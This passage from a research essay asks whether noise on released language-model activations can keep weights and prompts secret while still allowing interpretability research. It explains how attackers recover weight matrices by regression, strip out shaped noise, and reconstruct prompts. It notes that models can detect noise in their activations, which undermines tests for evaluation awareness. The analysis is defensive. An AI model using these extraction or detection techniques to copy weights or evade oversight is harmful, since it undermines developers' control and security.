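It isn't clear how much of the resulting models' ability comes from Claude. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios argued in an April 2026 White House memo that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest otherwise, since their distilled student models improved further with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring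 large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

### What noise on activations could still protect

If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, Alibaba collected about 150 billion tokens in three months. A research project might request activations for a million tokens. To help someone copy the model as much as Alibaba's text would, the activations for each token would have to be as useful as 150,000 tokens of ordinary output. This seems unlikely for copying behaviour, because the student model also needs a wide variety of examples, and a million tokens contain far fewer. But activations for a million tokens are enough to recover a weight matrix by regression, so adding noise to them matters much more for keeping the weights secret than for protecting capabilities.

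The comparison changes for models whose text outputs aren't sold. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. If outside researchers could query such a model, a dishonest researcher could distil it from its ordinary answers, and adding noise to the activations wouldn't prevent that.

Hidden reasoning is a harder case, because activations can reveal it even when the interface doesn't show the text. Suppose a researcher receives h, the final vector before the logits, for every token of the hidden reasoning. An attacker who has recovered W can multiply h by W to see which token the model was about to write.

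Adding noise to h does surprisingly little to prevent copying. If the entries of h have typical size 1 and each row of W has length 1, noise as strong as h changes each logit by only about 1. A token whose logit is 7 higher than all the others would still come first at least 98% of the time. Where the model was less certain, the attacker would get some words wrong, but the experiments with expanded summaries suggest that a rough reconstruction is good enough to train on.

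A developer could avoid this leak by withholding the activations for the hidden reasoning. But a researcher would most want those activations when checking whether a model's stated reasons match what it computes.

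## How much probes, steering vectors and sparse features lose

Many research methods read an activation along one direction at a time, so they benefit from the same geometry that lets an attacker work out a model's next word despite strong noise.

### One direction out of thousands

Suppose a released activation h has d = 4,096 entries of typical size 1, which gives it a length of √4,096 = 64. The developer adds independent, normally distributed noise z with standard deviation σ to every entry. The noise has a length of about σ√d, so at σ = 1 it is as long as the activation itself. But a linear probe computes a single number from the vector, its projection onto some direction u of length 1:

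u·(h + z) = u·h + u·z

The standard deviation of u·z is only σ, however large d is. The rest of the noise lies in the other 4,095 directions, which don't affect the probe's output.

Take the auditor who wants to know whether a model's activations reveal a user's politics. Suppose that along u the averages for conservative and liberal users are 8 apart, and that within each group the activations vary with a standard deviation of 2. A probe with its cut-off halfway between the averages is right with probability Φ(4/√(4 + σ²)):

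| Noise σ | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 96.3% |
| 3 | 86.6% |
| 10 | 65.2% |

The auditor also has to find u, and has only noisy activations to find it with. The simplest way is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. With n prompts in each group, the noise left in the difference has a length of σ√(2d/n). At σ = 1 and n = 1,000 that is 2.9, compared with a true difference of 8, and the estimated direction is about 20 degrees off. With only 200 prompts per group it is 39 degrees off. At σ = 10 the auditor would need 100,000 prompts per group to get back to 20 degrees. (The natural variation between prompts adds some error too, with or without noise.)

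So a probe on a single token can tolerate strong noise, as long as the researcher had enough examples to train it.

### Measured losses for probes

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this directly on early training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers. The probes had to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Reblitz-Richardson averaged each sentence's activations into one vector, trained the probes on clean vectors, and then added Gaussian noise to the test vectors. The paper reports the lowest tested noise level at which accuracy fell below 60%.

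After 36,000 training steps, the probes averaged 95% accuracy without noise. Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer so that its entries had a typical size of 1. With this scaling, accuracy fell below 60% at an average σ of 15, which means the noise was fifteen times as strong as the activation.

An accuracy of 60% is little better than guessing, though, and a researcher would care more about accuracy under weaker noise. If the probes' scores are roughly normally distributed, these results imply that noise as strong as the activation would lower accuracy from 95% to between 84% and 93%. The range is wide because the tested noise levels were about a factor of three apart. The probes also had the advantage of clean training data, which an outside researcher wouldn't get.

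Less noise is enough to obscure subtler properties. In a second set of sentences, the moral difference depended on context, such as whether someone lies to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Accuracy on these was about 77% without noise and fell below 60% at an average σ of 5.9.

Noise can also produce differences between models that probes on clean activations don't show. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early version of OLMo on three collections of text: fables, blunt statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. The best probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three models. But the model trained on blunt statements tolerated noise of 1.37 times its activations' size, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. A researcher who studied all three through the same noise might conclude that the model trained on blunt statements had learned less about morality, when it had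 only encoded the moral distinction with a smaller margin.

A developer can't simply use one σ for a whole model. In OLMo, the typical size of an activation entry grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 would be about as large as the late activations and nearly eight times as large as the early ones.

Ordinary rounding inside a model already adds a little noise. Servers process queries in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) found that in 16-bit bfloat16 arithmetic this typically moves an activation by about 1% of its length. Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models to recognise spam or positive film reviews, then tested each under other batch sizes and number formats. On activations from the end of the prompt, accuracy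 never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual predictions changed.

Methods that compare activations with their nearest neighbours were more sensitive. When Khatri listed each activation's ten nearest neighbours, changing the batch size in bfloat16 replaced about one in forty of them. A researcher who clusters activations to group similar texts would therefore notice noise at much lower levels than one who uses a linear probe.

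### Steering with a noisy average

A steering vector is an average, so it should withstand noise well. Goel and colleagues, who add noise to such vectors to protect the examples behind them, give the most detailed test. Each example, or demonstration, is a question with one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that doesn't. Their method, PSA, works as follows:

1. For each demonstration, subtract the activation at the last token of the second answer from the activation at the last token of the first.
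2. Clip the difference to a length of C and divide it by C, so that its length is at most 1.
3. Average the n differences and add Gaussian noise to every coordinate.
4. Add the noisy average to the model's activations at every token, in five middle layers.

Replacing one demonstration can at most turn a difference of length 1 around, which moves the average by 2/n. The Gaussian mechanism then gives

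σ = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε)

With 200 demonstrations, ε = 2 and δ = 0.001, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.019. Protecting a single difference in the same way (n = 1) would take a standard deviation of 3.8. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that noise would have a length of about 240 and would drown out the signal, which has a length of 1. Even with 200 demonstrations, the noise has a total length of about 1.2, which is longer than the average it protects. The vector can still steer the model because only about 0.019 of that length lies along the intended direction.

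Goel and colleagues fixed σ at 0.02 and used 290 to 1,000 demonstrations per behaviour. This gave an ε of 0.4 to 1.32 for each layer, or 2.0 to 6.6 for all five layers together. The two smallest datasets have a per-layer ε above 1, which the textbook proof doesn't cover, but the noise is still sufficient.

The tests covered seven behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, refusal, acceptance of being shut down, a preference for short-term rewards, cooperation with other AI systems against human interests, and willingness to be modified. The score was how often the model chose the answer showing the behaviour. On Llama-2 7B, adding the noise to an already clipped vector lowered the score by at most 2.8 percentage points, and in a few cases the score rose.

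That matters because steering itself often changed the score by only a few points. At one clipping length, Llama-2 chose the refusing answer 69.7% of the time without steering, 73.5% with a clean vector and 70.7% with a noisy one, so the noise cancelled most of the effect. PSA did better on willingness to be modified, where the clean vector raised the score from 79.7% to 89.6% and the noise reduced that gain by only half a point.

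With stronger noise (σ = 0.08), the steered model scored lower than the unsteered one on four of the seven behaviours. In a test on Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the noise did less damage as the models got larger.

Goel and colleagues also tried to detect individual demonstrations. In each of 1,000 trials, they planted one of two invented place names in the data, prompted the steered model 100 times, and guessed which name they had planted from how often one of them appeared. On Llama-2 with a clean vector, the attack had a false alarm rate of 4% and missed 1.8% of the planted names. With the noisy vector, those rates rose to 10% and 19%. They report an empirical ε of 0.6 for the noisy vector, well below the guaranteed limit of 2.0. However, their formula gives about 2.1 for those rates, and sampling error could explain the small excess over the limit.

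The attack's success is harder to explain. Replacing one of 1,000 demonstrations moves the average by at most 0.002, a tenth of the noise in any direction. Even an ideal attacker combining all five layers could reach an advantage (detection rate minus false alarm rate) of only 9%, but the reported rates give 71%. The test therefore can't have matched the published method exactly. Perhaps the planted names appeared in many demonstrations, or every trial reused the same noise.

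The same averaging applies when an outside researcher builds a steering vector from noisy activations, so the auditor's 1,000 pairs would again give a direction about 20 degrees off.

### Sparse features on a single token

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a city or a grammatical error. The SAE projects the activation onto one direction per feature and discards the values below a threshold, which leaves only the active features.

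Noise adds about σ to each of these projections, just as it does for a probe. The difference is that an SAE makes thousands of projections at once, and some of them will be large by chance. With 16,384 features and no signal at all, the expected numbers are:

| Strength | Features that exceed it by chance |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 373 |
| 3σ | 22 |
| 4σ | 0.5 |

The largest chance value averages about 4.0σ. A standard upper bound on that average is σ√(2 ln 16,384), or 4.4σ. (These figures treat the projections as independent, which is only approximately true.)

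Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has activations with 2,304 entries. If their typical size is 1, an activation has a length of 48. If that activation is the sum of a hundred equally strong features at right angles to each other, each feature has a strength of 4.8, just above the strongest values that noise produces by chance at σ = 1. A feature half as strong, at 2.4, would be lost among some 130 others that are as strong only because of noise. A list of the features active on that token would have the strongest ones near the top and mostly false entries below them.

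Checking one feature chosen in advance is easier because only one projection can produce false positives, but these are still a problem when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, and the researcher counts any value above 3σ as active. Noise alone exceeds that threshold on 1.35 tokens in a thousand, so more than half of the apparent activations are false. Raising the threshold to 4σ reduces the false share to about 3%, but the researcher then misses all weaker activations.

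Averaging solves most of this problem when a researcher has many examples. If they compare a hundred deceptive answers with a hundred honest ones and average each feature over each group, the noise in each difference shrinks to about 0.14σ and the largest chance difference to about 0.6σ. But a researcher studying the exact moment when a model decided to deceive doesn't have a hundred tokens to average.

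### Features in models with rounded weights

Rounding a model's weights also damages its features. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, then ran the original and rounded versions on identical text. Duan applied the same SAE, trained on the original model, to the activations of both versions, and counted a feature as surviving if its activations in the two had a correlation above 0.9.

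| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity seemed to improve even though nearly a fifth of its features changed. In a second test with longer contexts, it seemed to improve even at 6 bits, where almost half of the features changed. These improvements are somewhat suspect because the unrounded Gemma's perplexity was 459 in the first test and 46 in the second, both high for this model. The feature measurements don't depend on perplexity.

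Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were blurred but did not disappear. No active feature in Gemma fell below a correlation of 0.5. Weak features suffered most, as expected from the calculation for random noise. When Duan sorted Gemma's features by their highest activation, 92% of the strongest quarter survived at 6 bits, but only 5% of the weakest quarter did. Rare features did no worse than common ones of similar strength. Rounding weights differs in this respect from adding noise to a released activation, where false alarms far outnumber true detections of rare features.

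Duan rounded the model's weights, so every layer computed something slightly different and passed its errors on to the next. The SAE's results were less clear partly because the model itself had changed, so they don't show what happens when a developer rounds the activations it releases instead.

Rounding only a released copy would do far less harm. If almost all entries lie between −4 and 4, a 6-bit format has steps of 0.125, and the rounding errors act like noise with σ = 0.036. Chance activations would then reach only about 0.14, against 4.8 for an average feature in the example. But the developer would have to scale each coordinate separately, because language models have a few very large activations, as Khatri notes. If one entry is 100, a single scale for all of them would round most of the others to zero.

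The results of an earlier study, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), seem more encouraging for compressed models. The study pruned GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B by removing half of the weights in their attention and feed-forward parts. An SAE trained on the original model still worked on the pruned one. For Gemma's residual stream, it accounted for 86.7% of the variance in the activations, compared with 88.3% for a new SAE trained on the pruned model.

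Gupte and colleagues mostly judged the SAE as a whole, while Duan followed each feature from token to token. The difference matters because an SAE can rebuild an activation well using a somewhat different mix of features. When Duan also pruned Gemma, using a cruder method that removed only 16% of the weights, 38.6% of the features survived by the correlation test. Duan's result is more relevant to a researcher who wants to rely on the label of a particular feature.

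### Patching, attribution and circuits

Some methods look for the parts of a model that cause a behaviour. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and measures how the output changes. For example, after "Anna and Tom arrived, and Anna handed the keys to", a model should continue with "Tom". If replacing the output of one component makes "Anna" more likely, that component probably helps the model keep track of the names. *Circuit discovery* repeats the test for every connection between components and keeps those that affect the output.

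Most connections have tiny effects, so the method depends on measuring small differences. Suppose patching a connection changes an output by 0.01, and the developer adds fresh noise with σ = 0.1 to every released output. The difference between two outputs then has noise with σ ≈ 0.14. For the effect to stand out by three standard deviations, the researcher has to average about 1,800 such differences. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has roughly 32,000 connections, so testing each one this way would take about 58 million measurements.

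If the developer computes the noise from the prompt alone, the patched and unpatched runs carry the same noise, and subtracting one from the other removes it. A researcher can then measure the patch's exact effect, but an attacker can get exact differences in the same way. A careful developer would therefore make the noise depend on the patch as well.

Experiments with rounding show how easily circuit discovery fails. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ACDC, a program that automates the search for circuits. They scored it by how well it ranked the connections of a known circuit above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They then rounded all weights and activations from 32 bits to 8.

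| Task | ACDC at 32 bits | ACDC at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of names | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Comparing numbers | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.95 | 0.47 |

The 8-bit format rounded many small changes to zero. Its smallest step is about 0.016, according to Wang and colleagues, while ACDC may need to detect effects as small as 0.001. When they kept the attention head under test at 32 bits and the other heads at 8, the score on the names task recovered to 0.96. This rounding was deterministic and happened inside the model, so the numbers don't carry over to random noise on a released copy, but ACDC would still need to detect very small effects there.

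*Attribution* methods are cheaper because they estimate all the patches from one gradient. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to an activation, swapping h for h′ changes the output by approximately

g·(h′ − h)

Here both vectors may be noisy, and we lose the advantage of reading along one known direction. Suppose the gradient g and the difference h′ − h are unaligned and each have 4,096 entries of typical size 1, so their product has a typical size of 64. If the noise in each vector is as strong as the vector itself, the product gains three errors of about 64 each: the noise in g times the true difference, the true gradient times the noise in the difference, and the two noises multiplied together. The combined error is about 111, nearly twice the size of the true product. With noise a tenth as strong, the error falls to about 9.

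In practice the noise would have to be even weaker. Two prompts that differ by one name produce similar activations, so h′ − h can be much shorter than h, and noise that is small relative to the activation may be large relative to the difference. Attribution also starts out less accurate. In the PAHQ experiments, the attribution method scored 0.71 on the names task without any rounding.

A developer could try to scramble the model's representations instead of adding noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 Small with a secretly shuffled vocabulary and looked for the circuit that keeps track of names. They report that activation patterns within the attention heads changed a lot, while the overall division of work between the layers remained. But they compared this model with the standard GPT-2,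 which OpenAI trained on different text, so some of the change may come from the new training rather than the shuffling.

### When the noise is inside the model

All the calculations for released activations assume that the developer adds noise to a copy of them. If the developer adds noise during the forward pass instead, a researcher may precisely measure a model that nobody else uses.

Tiny disturbances can change what a language model writes. In Khatri's experiments with bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts. By the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens in 25% of cases. The probes still worked, but they were applied to different text. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of their classifications changed, compared with at most 0.15% where it had stayed the same.

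Stronger noise can make a model incoherent. In one example, Goel and colleagues asked Llama-2 for the capital of France with noise added to its steering vector. It answered correctly at a noise level of 0.02, but at 0.06 it replied with a string of further questions about France.

The model may also detect the noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave two sentences to each of eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They added noise throughout the layers while the model processed one of the sentences, then asked it which one they had perturbed. All the models reached at least about 80% accuracy at some noise level, and most reached 100%.

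Simple confusion doesn't explain this. At the noise levels that Fornasiere and colleagues used in their later tests, the models still answered more than 95% of easy questions about the same kind of sentences correctly. When the researchers showed a model only one sentence and asked whether they had perturbed it, without noise no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise in the usable range, most said yes at least 95.9% of the time.

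The models were answering a direct question, so the experiment doesn't show that they would notice noise unprompted or behave differently because of it. The result still seriously complicates research on whether a model recognises safety tests. If the developer adds noise during every research session and never for customers, the model could infer from the noise that it is under study. A researcher who then found signs of test awareness in its activations wouldn't know whether the test or the noise had caused them.

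Researchers sometimes add noise to a model on purpose. Fornasiere and colleagues cite work that adds noise to a model's weights to find out whether the model is deliberately underperforming. But in that case the researcher chooses the noise and can compare the result with a noise-free run.

### Averages, single tokens and small differences

The table compares the main methods when noise on a released copy is as strong as the signal, meaning σ equals the typical size of an entry. The result for probes is an estimate from Reblitz-Richardson's measurements, and the other results come from the calculations above.

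| Method | What it needs | With noise as strong as the signal | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Averages | About 20 degrees off with 1,000 pairs | More pairs |
| Comparing SAE features between two sets of texts | Averages | Works for all but very weak features | More texts |
| Linear probe | Single tokens or sentences, read along one direction | Accuracy falls from 95% to between 84% and 93% | More training examples |
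| One SAE feature chosen in advance | Single tokens, read along one direction | Works if the feature is strong, with many false alarms if it is weak and rare | A higher threshold |
| All SAE features on one token | Single tokens, read along thousands of directions | An average feature barely stands out | Weaker noise |
| Attribution | Products of two noisy vectors | The error is nearly twice the result | Averaging over many prompts |
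| Activation patching and circuit discovery | Small differences between outputs | Most effects disappear | Thousands of measurements per connection, or much weaker noise |

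## Whether any noise level serves both secrecy and research

When noise is as strong as the signal, most research on circuits and single tokens fails, but a thief can still use regression to recover a weight matrix to within about 6%. This suggests that no noise level serves both secrecy and research. However, the most direct experiment on whether one noise level can serve two purposes tried to protect the prompt, not the weights.

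### No compromise in 1,536 attempts

Different prompts almost never produce the same activation, so an exact activation identifies its prompt. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested whether Gaussian noise could prevent this without ruining the model. The setting is a service that stores activations or sends them to another machine, and later continues computing from them. Bell added noise to the activation at a prompt's last token and measured two things:

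- *Utility* is how often the model picks the same next token from the noisy activation as from the exact one.
- *Privacy* depends on how often an attacker can pick the right prompt out of 50,000 candidates, by comparing the noisy activation with each candidate's exact activation.

Bell set a low bar for serving both research and secrecy. The token had to match at least half the time, and the best attacker could succeed at most half the time. Across five open models, 32 layers and many shapes and strengths of noise, none of the 1,536 settings met both conditions. None passed even when the token had to match only 20% of the time. At 10%, three settings passed, all in the earliest layers of GPT-2 Small.

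Prompts are hard to hide even with strong noise. In the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, activations have an average length of 87, or about 3.2 per entry, so noise with σ = 5 is about 1.6 times as strong as the signal. The best attacker still identified 99.4% of the prompts because, as with probes, only the noise along the line between two candidates matters. If two activations are 50 apart, the noise along that line has to exceed 25, or five standard deviations, before the attacker picks the wrong one. That happens about once in 3.5 million comparisons.

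Bell also trained a network to reconstruct GPT-2 prompts from the activations at every token. Without noise, it recovered 94% of 32-token prompts word for word. With noise at σ = 5, it recovered 23% of the prompts word for word, but 95% of the individual tokens.

### The Fisher matrix and a bound that grows with width

A model's predictions depend heavily on some directions in an activation and hardly at all on others, so a developer would like to put the noise where it does little damage. The *Fisher matrix* F measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. A small change v to the activation moves the predicted probabilities by about

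½ vᵀFv

in nats, the unit of KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with sensitivities of 4 and 0.01. With a budget of half a nat, the developer can afford noise with a variance of 0.25 on the first coordinate or 100 on the second.

The budget has to cover every direction in which two prompts might differ, and a wide model has thousands of them. Call the budget K, and rescale each direction by its sensitivity. The variances of the noise in all d directions then add up to at most 2K, so at least one direction gets no more than 2K/d. If two activations are a rescaled distance ρ apart in that direction, the number of standard deviations of noise between them is at least

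ρ · √(d/2K)

If K = 1 and ρ = 1, the difference between the two activations is large enough to move the predictions by half a nat. The activations are then about 20 standard deviations apart in a model of width 768 and 45 apart in one of width 4,096.

This bound applies to any Gaussian noise that covers all directions, but it concerns the worst direction, and perhaps no two real prompts differ in that direction. Bell therefore doesn't use it to explain the 1,536 failures. The bound rules out a guarantee for every possible pair of activations, while the experiment covers prompts that people might write.

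One type of noise, which gives each coordinate a variance inversely proportional to its sensitivity, did hide the prompts in all 32 layers. At σ = 5 (a scale setting here, since the noise differs between coordinates), the best attacker found at most 0.1% of prompts, but the noise shifted the model's predictions by about 9 to 16 nats. At 9 nats, the tokens that the original model would have chosen become, on a geometric average, 8,000 times less likely. Setting the noise by differential privacy also disrupted the predictions. Even at ε = 16, where the guarantee is very weak, Bell puts the shift at roughly 8 to 15 nats.

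### A thirteenfold gain that vanished

On Mistral-7B, Bell added noise to only 128 of the 4,096 directions, choosing ones along which prompts differ a lot but predictions change little. An attacker who ranked 500 candidates by ordinary distance found 7% of the prompts. With other kinds of noise that damaged predictions equally, the attacker found 93% to 95%, so Bell's method looked like a thirteenfold improvement.

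Then Bell told the attacker the shape of the noise. The attacker ignored the 128 noisy directions, compared the other 3,968, which were exact, and identified every prompt at every noise level. A developer can't keep the shape secret if each answer gets fresh noise, because anyone can measure it from the differences between repeated answers.

### Changing the model instead

Bell then tried to get around the problem by redesigning the model. A *split-memory transformer* divides each activation into a narrow trunk and a wide memory. The logits depend only on the trunk, and the memory influences the trunk through a connection that starts out very weak. If the memory holds most of the information that distinguishes one prompt from another, the developer can add strong noise there with little effect on the logits.

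Bell compared designs by calculating how much less an informed attacker learns from well-shaped noise than from equal noise in every direction, for the same harm to predictions. The reduction was at most a factor of 9.3 in existing models and 1.1 to 1.3 in a small standard GPT trained for comparison. It was 21 to 33 in the split model with the narrowest trunk, 64 of 768 coordinates. In Bell's plot, the split model combines moderate utility with moderate privacy, which no tested noise achieved in an ordinary model.

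It also predicts text much less well. Its loss was 6.08 nats per token, compared with 4.23 for the standard GPT, which is like choosing among 437 equally likely tokens instead of 69. (One appendix gives a far smaller gap, which conflicts with the main results.) The gap grew from 1.18 nats at 30 million parameters to 2.15 at a billion. All of these models were trained on only 164 million tokens, far too few for the largest, so longer training might narrow the gap. But a laboratory that wants to open an existing frontier model would still have to train a new one to use this method.

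### Other attempts to protect prompts

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies split inference, in which a phone computes a model's first few layers and sends the activations to a server, which computes the rest. In the paper's attack, ActInv, a server that knows all the weights tries to recover the input. It starts from random input vectors, adjusts them until they produce the activations it received, and replaces each with the nearest token. Without noise, about 96% to 100% of the tokens it reconstructed were correct.

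They then added noise to the activations of two small models and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 4:

| Model | Noise level | Reconstructed tokens that were correct | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 95% | 2.64 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 4% | 0.54 |
| Falcon3-1B | 0.1 | 96% | 1.98 |
| Falcon3-1B | 1 | 79% | 0.53 |

On Falcon, the noise ruined the answers before it hid the prompt.

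Their own defence, PriPert, calculates which changes to an activation would most disrupt the reconstruction, and in the main experiments it makes those changes by setting entries to zero. With 70% of entries zeroed on Qwen3-0.6B, only 18% of reconstructed tokens were correct, and answer quality stayed at 2.63. On Falcon, the same setting left 33% of tokens correct and lowered quality to 0.89. The Qwen result looks like the compromise that Bell couldn't find, which is possible in principle because zeroing entries isn't the same as adding Gaussian noise.

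The test may also overstate the defence's protection, because the attacker's cosine distance penalises even the correct prompt. It divides by the full length of the attacker's candidate activation, including the entries that the defence removed. Fan and colleagues argue that their attacker already adapts to the defence because cosine distance ignores entries that are zero, but an attacker who compared only the remaining entries might do better. Since the thirteenfold gain vanished, this seems worth checking before anyone relies on PriPert.

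Noise has done no better at protecting text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a whole passage. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) used least squares to fit a matrix that converts a victim's embeddings into those of the attacker's own model, and a generator then turned the converted embeddings back into text. A thousand pairs of texts and embeddings were enough. The researchers tested several defences, including Gaussian noise and local differential privacy, which adds noise to each embedding separately, and found none effective.

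Local differential privacy is likely to have trouble serving both secrecy and research. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, cite an earlier proof that encodings of single inputs can't be both strongly indistinguishable and useful. For example, if the encodings of two X-rays are indistinguishable, a doctor can't use them to diagnose one patient and clear the other.

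Hwang and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee, a lower bound on the error of any reconstruction. Their bound combines how strongly the encoding responds to each direction of the input with what the attacker already knows about likely inputs. An earlier bound used only the total response. If an encoder preserves one direction almost perfectly and nearly discards another, the total makes both look easy to recover, while the new bound counts the discarded direction separately. They tested the new bound on small images, but the same mathematics is useful for weights.

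### From prompts to weights

In Bell's setting, the model has to continue from the noisy activation, so noise harms its predictions. A research interface can instead add noise to a copy of the activation and leave the model's computation unchanged. On GPT-2 Small, σ = 5 moved the predictions by nearly 5 nats on average, but many linear probes would still work on a copy with noise 1.6 times as strong as the signal. The failure of all 1,536 settings therefore doesn't prove that secrecy and research are incompatible.

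The attackers in these experiments also have information that a thief doesn't. Fan and colleagues give their server all the weights, and Bell's attacker has exact activations for a list that includes the right answer. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, considered a server without the weights of the layers that the user runs. The server recovered about 59% of tokens when two early layers ran on the user's machine and 35% when eight did.

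A prompt may pass through the interface only once, but the same weights help produce every answer. Bell proves that four independent noisy observations of one activation double the separation between two candidates, and a hundred multiply it by ten. Someone estimating the weights gets another noisy observation of them from every token of every prompt.

Applying the bound of Hwang and colleagues to weights shows how quickly these views accumulate. Take one row of a matrix, with 4,096 weights of typical size w, exact inputs and noise as strong as the output. If the weights look to the attacker like independent draws from a normal distribution, then after n input-output pairs no method can have a typical error per weight below

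w / √(1 + n/4096)

After 100 pairs this minimum is 99% of w, so the thief knows almost nothing about w. It falls to 82% after 2,000 pairs and 6% after a million, which is about what ordinary regression achieves. Noise therefore protects the weights only for a limited number of queries.

If a developer adds noise to only 128 of a matrix's 4,096 output directions, a thief can ignore those directions and solve for the rest of the matrix exactly from 4,096 pairs. This parallels the vanished gain on Mistral-7B.

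### One probe and one matrix

Most research findings that survive strong noise are averages over many examples, such as steering vectors and probe directions. A thief's estimate of a weight is also an average, so both the thief and a researcher who studies averages can make up for stronger noise by collecting more data. A researcher who wants to know why a model gave one particular answer can't do this, because they have only that answer to work with.

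Suppose a single matrix has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and the developer adds noise as strong as the signal to both. The auditor from the earlier example wants to detect a user's politics from the outputs, and collects 1,000 prompts from conservative users and 1,000 from liberal ones. With one output vector per prompt, the auditor gets a direction about 20 degrees off the true one, which is close enough for a useful probe.

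If each prompt has 500 tokens and the interface returns the vectors for all of them, the download contains a million input-output pairs. From those pairs, the regression that corrects for noisy inputs recovers all 16.8 million weights to within about 13%, and an honest auditor could send exactly the same requests as a thief.

The next table shows what happens as the noise gets stronger. The accuracy column assumes that the auditor has already found the right direction, so more training data can't raise the accuracy.

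| Noise relative to signal | Prompts needed per group | Probe accuracy on one token | Pairs needed for a matrix with 13% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 96% | 1 million |
| 3 | 9,000 | 87% | 45 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 65% | 5 billion |

As noise increases, the amount of data the thief needs grows faster than the amount the auditor needs, because noise on the inputs and noise on the outputs both make the thief's regression harder. With noise three times as large as the signal, a thief with a million input-output pairs would still estimate the weights with an error of more than half the size of a typical weight, while the auditor's probe would be right 87% of the time. Some noise levels therefore hinder the thief and leave some research possible, if the developer also limits how much data anyone can collect.

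Little research is possible in that range. When the noise is three times the signal, attribution on the earlier example has an error ten times as large as the result. In a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, the strongest false feature would typically reach 12, compared with 4.8 for a real feature of average strength. Researchers could still study a strong direction they have chosen in advance, or compare large sets of texts.

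### Could a query cap stop the thief first?

Noise is a much better defence when combined with a cap on the number of pairs. Without noise, a thief can solve for the whole matrix from 4,096 exact pairs. With noise as strong as the signal, a thief needs about a million pairs to make a copy with an error of 6% to 13%. A developer who adds this noise can therefore set the cap up to 250 times as high for a similar level of risk.

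The developer also has to cap the number of pairs the auditor receives, rather than the number of prompts. A cap of 2,000 prompts keeps the matrix safe if the interface returns a pair only for the last token of each prompt, since the auditor then gets at most 2,000 pairs. If the interface returns a pair for every token, the same cap doesn't protect the matrix, because a single prompt can yield many pairs.

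A cap for each project works only if projects don't share data. Five hundred studies of 2,000 tokens each add up to a million pairs, whether one laboratory runs them over several years or several laboratories cooperate. A cap on anonymous accounts would achieve little, since Alibaba reportedly moved its traffic after Anthropic banned almost 5,000 accounts. Pooling is easier to prevent among a few dozen approved research groups, but much of the protection then comes from the approval process.

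A cap also rules out some research before it rules out theft. The circuit search on GPT-2 Small in the earlier example needed about 58 million measurements, even with fairly weak noise. A cap of a million tokens would stop that search but still let a thief copy a matrix at moderate noise.

### Does prompt-dependent noise help?

Noise that depends on the prompt does little to a thief estimating a linear map, who needs thousands of different inputs anyway.

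A researcher studying one answer loses much more, because repeating the query no longer reduces the noise. Rewording the prompt gives new noise, but it may also change the behaviour they want to explain, especially if it depends on exact wording. For example, a model that detects a safety test from one phrase may miss it when that phrase is reworded.

So this kind of noise makes the imbalance worse. It is still useful for protecting prompts and other secrets that appear only once, where a second independent view would help the attacker.

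### Is a deep network harder to copy than one matrix?

A model the size of Llama 2 7B has 224 large matrices in its 32 layers, and one pass through the model produces an input and an output for each of them. If the interface releases all of these, a thief can use the same million tokens to estimate every matrix, although matrices with more inputs need up to 2.7 times as many tokens for the same accuracy. The thief would have to download about 4 terabytes per million tokens, which the developer should notice.

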